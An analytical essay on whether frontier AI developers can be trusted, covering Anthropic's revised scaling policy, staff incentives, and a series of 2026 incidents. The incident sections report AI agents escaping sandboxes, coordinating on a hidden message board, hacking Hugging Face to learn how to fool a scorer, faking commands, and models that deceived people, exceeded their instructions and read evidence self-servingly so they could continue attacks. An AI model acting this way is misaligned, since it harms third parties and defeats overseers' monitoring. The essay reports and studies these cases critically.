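Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide Claude's character and values. His public explanation of the move was unusually harsh about his new employer. He put the chance that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and said that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also thought that nobody in a wiser world would let any of these companies try to build it.

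The best plan Carlsmith knew of for making superintelligence safe was to get lucky or to have AI solve the problem. Luck would mean that no major scientific advance was needed. Otherwise, people would have to rely on less capable AI systems to do the research very quickly, even as the results became increasingly hard to check, and some of those systems might be working against them. Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year writing up this plan, and it had made him more pessimistic.

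He joined anyway because he thought the world was probably better with Anthropic than without it, since the company was unusually likely to do useful things such as sharing evidence of danger, supporting good regulation and setting an example for others. He cautioned that anyone making this comparison has to consider what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and should not count on the company to do good things that would cripple it commercially. He was less sure of the answer than he would have liked, but he also thought someone could do good work at a company that was harmful overall.

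Carlsmith therefore accepts much less of the trust argument than Anthropic does. He thinks the ordinary benefits of AI do not yet justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only acceptable excuse is that someone else would build it. He supports a global agreement to prevent that. He also thinks Anthropic might one day have to leave the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

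### When the argument works

Karnofsky and Carlsmith both weigh the benefit of having a careful developer near the front against the harm of faster progress. The overall risk of disaster is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*, where *p* is the chance that the careful developer leads when AI becomes dangerous, *c* is the risk if it leads, and *r* is the risk if a rival leads.

Suppose that more capabilities research at the careful company raises its chance of leading by *d*. The overall risk falls by *d*(*r* − *c*). But the same research brings powerful AI closer, which leaves less time to prepare and adds some risk *a* whoever wins. The work makes the world safer only if

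*d*(*r* − *c*) > *a*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the work raises the careful developer's chance of leading from 20% to 22%, and the risk of disaster is 15% if it leads and 20% if a rival does. The work then lowers the overall risk by 2% of 5 points, or 0.1 points. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 1 point, this gain equals that from about five weeks of preparation. Work that brings powerful AI forward by more than that does net harm, even if the careful developer is safer and the work makes it more likely to lead.

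Nobody knows the true values, and they could be far from these. If the careful developer's risk were only 5%, the gain would be three times as large. If an extra year were worth 3 points, the original gain would offset only 12 days of acceleration. The gain shrinks if competition makes the developers behave alike, which can happen in two very different ways.

| What competition does | Risk if the careful developer leads | Risk if a rival leads | Overall risk, 20% chance of leading | Overall risk, 22% chance of leading | Gain |
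|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the difference intact | 15% | 20% | 19.0% | 18.9% | 0.1 points |
| Makes the careful developer cut most of its extra precautions | 19% | 20% | 19.8% | 19.78% | 0.02 points |
| Makes it cut all of them | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | None |
| Makes rivals adopt them | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | None |

In the third case, the careful developer's lead brings no benefit, so any acceleration only does harm. In the last case, it no longer matters who leads, but the world is much safer. Karnofsky is mostly hoping for something like the last case. If the careful company's example reduced the risk from its rivals by half a point, from 20% to 19.5%, overall risk would fall by a further 0.39 points, about four times the gain from the better chance of winning. Its presence could instead make rivals hurry. If that raised their risk by half a point, the loss would be equally large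 and would far outweigh the gain from the better chance of winning.

An individual employee can apply the same test. One person changes the odds by far less than 2 points but also speeds up progress by far less, so the result depends on the ratio of the two. Safety researchers seem to have a good ratio because they add little to capabilities directly, though they may add to them indirectly. Karnofsky has noticed that when safety staff leave, companies often reassign capabilities staff to replace them. If so, a safety researcher who joins may free someone else to work on capabilities.

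### What Anthropic promised about pausing

In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It did so that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the original policy that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

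The table covers the promise in every version up to July 2026. It is based on Anthropic's changelogs, which are on the company's website and at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing | Other relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause training if safeguards fell behind | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
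| 2.1, March 2025 | No change | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No change | Security standard for the current level no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Public safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No change, but says explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Clearer threshold for AI research |
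| 3.2, April 2026 | No change | Company's trustees can request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3, May 2026 | No change | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No change | Threshold for AI research revised again |

The important change came in version 3.0, which dropped the pause. Anthropic (2026) presented this version as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest. Firstpost reported that the company had told Business Insider it dropped the pause because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy gives Karnofsky's argument that if one developer paused while the others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do,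 and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations if others do not.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, set out in an appendix that dates from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Under version 3.4, the first situation is that Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though it may stop waiting if it loses its lead. The second is that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

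Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but does not commit to it. This policy is close to what the leader does in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, where a team can take only as much precaution as its lead allows. It is reasonable for a company that thinks a lone pause would achieve nothing. But the trust argument depends on a careful developer being safer than its rivals, and in a close race Anthropic now promises only part of that difference, namely the safeguards it has said it will maintain whatever others do.

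### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The threshold for AI research was the first serious test of the new policy. AI that speeds up AI research could quickly bring all the other dangers closer. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the pause, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level that would require the company to present a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned AI. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had reached this level, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, explains why. It found that Claude had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, and that the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

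Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to advance at double their earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is also not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and leave the overall pace unchanged.

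On 2 November, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) relayed a statement to TechCrunch that future models might soon reach the threshold for recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI that builds better AI, but that current ones had not. Eight days later, in an amended filing for its public share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to count an acceleration that it only expects. By then, METR had estimated, from internal evidence mostly unavailable to the public, that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks.

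Anthropic declared the threshold met without waiting for proof, which counts in its favour, but the declaration has fewer consequences than it would have had a year earlier. Under the versions of the policy in force until February, Anthropic would have had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Now it has to take steps such as logging all its AI development, having AI search the logs for sabotage, and publishing a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. At this level, it recommends that all companies in the industry protect their models against thieves backed by leading states, and even against their own chief executives. Anthropic has not promised to wait until it can meet this standard itself, unless one of the two situations involving competitors applies.

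### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some also decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

Karnofsky's defence is that the policies were never meant as promises to pause unilaterally. He helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, and METR's original proposal allowed a company to go ahead if its competitors were doing so with equally dangerous models, as long as it was open about it. The aim was to push companies to build safeguards in time and to give regulators something to copy. He gives examples of this working, such as Anthropic's security team getting more staff because it could not otherwise meet the new requirements. By the summer of 2025 he was saying openly that "we do need to get rid of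 some of this unilateral pause stuff". He thought some companies had made commitments they would not really have kept, and that revising these was better than pretending they would.

That is a fair account of what METR proposed, but it does not settle what Anthropic led people to believe. Anthropic's summary of version 2.0 describes a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and mentions no exception for competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the change, Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast, and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them.

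The commenter had been asking about an older complaint that Anthropic had broken a promise not to advance the state of the art. Employees told him that any such promise had been vague, and that he should hold Anthropic to its scaling policy, which was the explicit commitment. Anthropic then removed the central part of that policy too. For anyone deciding how far to trust a developer, this sequence is more troubling than either change alone.

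The older grievance also concerns investors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed. Its published statements only partly support the charge. In 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress and had held Claude back, but also that careful researchers must not fall far behind the frontier. That statement contained no promise that the later releases broke. It is harder to establish what the company's leaders said in private.

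Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal business. By his reading, Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, and its core business plan was to have AI improve AI because it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic's safety policy treats AI improving AI as a danger threshold, so on this reading the company was telling investors that it had to reach that threshold.

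*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public on 19 November. The day before, critics had published a statement accusing the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The statement soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) presents it as a challenge to the company's "safety" branding. The Center led the campaign and publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, so both accounts come from one side of the dispute. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a broader, acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it, in a year when staff resigned over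 safety and Claude models broke into outside systems during tests.

### Staff equity as a source of bias

Much of Anthropic's pay comes as equity, so its staff lose money if it does something safe but unprofitable. When Carlsmith announced his move, a commenter asked why he was comfortable accepting shares. The commenter said that someone whose job was to judge Claude's character should at least make sure an unfavourable judgement would not cost him a fortune.

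An Anthropic employee replied that their shares had little effect on their decisions. They had never noticed themselves thinking about their stake when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. They also expected to do a lot of good by giving away the money from the shares. Another commenter answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this as a risk but thought influences such as friends, status and feeling like an insider were much stronger. That may be true, but those influences mostly push people toward the same decisions as the money does.

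Several employees had promised to donate much of their equity, and one said the company would match such gifts, at three to one for relatively early staff who donated up to half of their shares. Such a pledge removes much of the selfish motive, but someone who plans to spend the money on preventing disasters still wants a high share price, and may find it easier to justify decisions that raise it.

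Well before the share sale, Wiblin put the stake held by Karnofsky's family at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money but did not expect anyone to believe him. He said people should take into account the incentives of anyone at an AI company, though he did not think financial interests were completely different from ideology or personal history, which also distort people's views.

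The bias would matter most in the cases that Karnofsky found hardest, where nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. One commenter doubted that it would ever be obvious in a particular case that human survival was at stake, and thought that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's present policy leaves many such decisions to the company's own judgement, including whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals are safe enough. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company, appoints some of the company's directors, but Mowshowitz reads the share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

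In a long reply to the objection, Carlsmith agreed that refusing the shares would largely remove the financial conflict, but he also valued what the money could do for charity, his family and his own independence. He decided to accept them for now and keep the question open. He also considered whether the company could pay its safety staff the same amount in cash. That would avoid making safety jobs less attractive than capabilities jobs, but it would not remove the conflict for the company's leaders, who own the most shares and have the most say over whether to stop.

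## How leading developers behaved in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Over the next few months OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a release, and the heads of both companies called for a slowdown. The premise that the leading developers will act well is tested more severely by these events than it can be by the companies' policies and founding documents.

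### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

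The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not be used to reach the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone on a virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, and those stuck on impossible tasks found that they could use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

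Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

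The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in anyway, although a few refused. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained commands that agents had faked. These were small trials of a technique for deceiving the scorer, and METR saw no mention of deceiving people in the agents' reasoning.

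The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and admitted several failures. Its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. The company had also not run its existing monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, on these tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. When it reran the test with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

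OpenAI had also missed warnings. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and testing resumed. OpenAI says the people leading that response did not know about the board or understand its significance.

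This mainly damages trust in OpenAI's competence. OpenAI had useful precautions and had not applied them, whereas Grace worried that well-meaning developers might not know how to make a system safe. An oversight would be a failure of competence, but if OpenAI left the monitors off to save time or computing power, that would be a sign of race pressure.

METR could not settle this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. The agreement also excluded the later break-in at OpenAI and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that it had kept in mind while drafting that the report might discourage companies from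 inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its conclusions.

### Anthropic's models in real systems

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had searched its own test records and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

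All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

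Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. An internal research model did stop once it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

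These incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's in some ways. Each run involved a single agent pursuing its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. Benton thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has avoided anything as bad as the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access, so a configuration mistake cannot explain that case.

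The Mythos 5 incident weakens Anthropic's claim to understand its own models. The company justifies building frontier models by what it can learn from them about making AI safer, but its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. In a simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the original incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. These results are a reason for someone outside Anthropic to check the judgements that its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves to the company.

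The two companies' failures also narrow the gap between the careful developer and its rivals, on which the numerical test in the previous section depends. Comparing four incidents at one company with one very large incident at another does not show how big the gap is, because the companies ran different tests, searched their records differently and had different amounts of luck.

### How much the companies disclosed

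OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. The disclosure was quick, but Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and an investigation might have found the source anyway. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of honesty because Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own files. It then published the most damaging transcript and corrected an explanation that had made its models look better than they were.

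Other AI executives complained in July that OpenAI had revealed too little, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It published one on 26 August, a modest example of a company keeping its word even though the report contained embarrassing admissions. However, Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents.

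OpenAI was slower in other cases. It apparently took weeks to tell officials that its agents had accessed Australian government medical data. In late September it disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case they found keys to a Department of Education data service, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that none of this appeared to expose private data.

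Anthropic gave METR better terms for investigating its incidents than OpenAI had. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets staff share confidential information. METR's earlier investigation of OpenAI may have made this easier by showing that a company could survive one. Karnofsky hopes good examples will have this kind of effect.

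### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. This may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again and said it expected to have to do so more often. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the second pause to a research model that had escaped a restricted training environment five days earlier.

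OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which is more than the simple race model would predict and more than Anthropic now promises to do when a careless rival is close behind. But the pauses were partial, and OpenAI itself decided when the danger had passed. Between pauses, it released GPT-6 Astra and revealed that it had a still more powerful model.

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The company had expected a major improvement, especially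 on tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

News that OpenAI had scrapped Astra 6.1 came the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for accepting such drawbacks. He doubts it was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, though. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face attack, and customers do not want an assistant that lies to them.

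The decision is fairly good evidence of OpenAI's intentions, but it would not have prevented the July attack, because the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. Cancelling a release protects customers, but preventing another such attack depends on how the company handles models internally. OpenAI also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

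On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it described as real. A model that met OpenAI's standard for release therefore had some of the same faults.

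Jackson argues that OpenAI should not have been the one to make the decision. Even if the company keeps deciding well, a competitor might use the delay to catch up or pull ahead, so he wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe to release. A commenter replied that only the company that made the model is entitled to withhold it. But a public regulator would not take that power away, since a company could still hold back a model the regulator had approved.

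### What the calls for a slower pace would require

In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had been convinced because AI had started to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet.

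He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that even an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk. Karnofsky had similarly argued that extra time would be valuable.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and in November Altman and Brockman made their own proposal. They wanted developers to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

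| Proposal | What a company would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September) | Give outside evaluators continuous access, like an employee's, to check its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models | Anthropic adopted it voluntarily |
| Coordination among democracies (Amodei, September) | Meet common safety standards and accept limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Needs other companies and government support |
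| Global coordination (Amodei, September) | Follow whatever terms governments can agree and verify, including with China | Depends on governments |
| Legislation (Amodei, November) | Assess risks, accept outside testing and evaluators, and obey limits on how quickly AI may help build better AI | Not law, though Anthropic says it has taken first steps |
| Capability limits (Altman and Brockman, November) | Show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed limit | Needs agreement on the limits and how to measure them |

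The one step that Anthropic took alone in September makes it easier for others to see what the company is doing, but does not oblige it to slow down. Amodei's November plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further. He wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, which he considered unworkable and undesirable.

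In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that assumption is wrong, waiting two or three months may achieve little.

Altman and Brockman's limits depend on a reliable measure of how capable a model is. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which OpenAI had accidentally rewarded cheating.

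Critics have called these proposals self-serving. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says all his suggestions benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what he wants the law to require. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

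A rule can benefit the company proposing it and still reduce risk, so it is more useful to ask whether the rule would constrain that company when it mattered. Karpf objects to embedded evaluators on these grounds. Bank supervisors have power because the government put them there, whereas evaluators invited by a company depend on its goodwill. If they earn much less than the engineers around them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. METR's admission that it considered how companies might react to its report supports his objection. The November plan's call for legally required evaluators partly answers it, but the difference in pay would remain.

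A company's lobbying is another test of whether it means what it says. New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. A company can consistently oppose mandatory audits and adopt voluntary safeguards, but it can also change the rules it sets for itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

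An agreement to slow down can also be anticompetitive. Customers would wait longer for better products, and the leading companies would be safe from being overtaken. Amodei said that coordination would let developers gain time without sacrificing "commercial advantage", which might lead companies to accept it and a competition authority to object. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Public rules that also applied to new competitors would be easier to defend than a private agreement, provided that smaller companies could afford to comply.

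The US government has shown little interest in a mandatory slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. Trump agreed that month to share information about AI dangers with China, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A developer can therefore call for binding limits without much risk of having to obey them soon. This makes such calls weaker evidence that the companies can be trusted, though it does not make their reasons wrong.

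### Leaving, staying and speaking out

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports both statements.

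Hubinger and Coxon agree about most of the facts. Hubinger defends Anthropic's intentions, while Coxon says good intentions do not make taking part in the race responsible. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. So even some senior safety and research staff at the leading developers do not claim the competence that the trust argument depends on.

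Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, left Anthropic shortly before Coxon did and was about to join METR. He thought that merely keeping progress at its current pace might be a success, and that it was technically possible. But he doubted it would have political support while outsiders could not see inside the companies, and he hoped to help change that at METR.

Bengio made the broadest appeal, asking people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He did not condemn those who stayed, but he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said he too had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and in October Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero gives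 some researchers a practical alternative, though it may not produce results before the companies build superintelligence.

The Hugging Face attack gives safety staff a reason to stay, though a much stronger one for those who can stop a dangerous test than for those who can only warn about it. OpenAI had monitors that might have prevented the breach, and someone with the authority to insist on using them could have made a large difference. Staff without that authority can achieve little. One team saw the warning signs in May, but the tests continued. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

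Leaving is easier to justify for someone whose work mainly makes models more capable, because staying adds directly to the acceleration that Coxon and Bengio fear. Karnofsky would point out that a replacement might do the same work. That would reduce the good that leaving does, but someone may still reasonably refuse to take part in a project they consider reckless.

Benton also gave up an insider's access when he moved to an outside evaluator, where his work depends on companies letting him in. METR learned as much as it did about the July attack because OpenAI supplied records and let staff answer questions. Outside checks therefore need insiders who are willing to talk, and companies or laws that allow them to.

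The evidence for speaking out is clearer than the evidence for either leaving or staying. The public learned of several incidents weeks or months late, and it cannot judge the companies' safety without information from inside. Hubinger, a senior employee, gave an alarming estimate and kept his job, though OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make others more cautious. Resigning can make a warning more credible because the person has given something up, but only if they explain why they left. Coxon's statement prompted Benton to publish his own reasons sooner and in more detail.

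Coxon told *Time* that many of his former colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. That may be realistic for one employee acting alone, but it is less convincing for the more than 1,100 who signed the July letter, because a company can replace one researcher much more easily than it can replace hundreds who make the same demand together.

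## Alignment researchers who withheld their work by default

The trust argument depends on careful developers putting new findings to better use than their rivals would. Some alignment researchers outside the frontier companies were unwilling to rely on this and withheld most of their results from everyone, including those companies.

The best-known example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

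### MIRI's policy and the reasons for it

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 update* (2018) that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the usual practice of publishing results unless there is a reason to withhold them.

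The policy covered a line of research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which underlies nearly all current AI and works by repeatedly adjusting a model's numbers. They hoped to find methods that people could understand and direct from the start.

Soares used two analogies to explain why success might be dangerous. MIRI's insights might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound instead of a single rounded number, making a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which the inventors of machine learning relied on even though it cannot itself recognise a cat in a photograph. Publishing them might then lead to more powerful AI years later. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance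 which ideas an insight would lead to, so he favoured delays, possibly very long ones.

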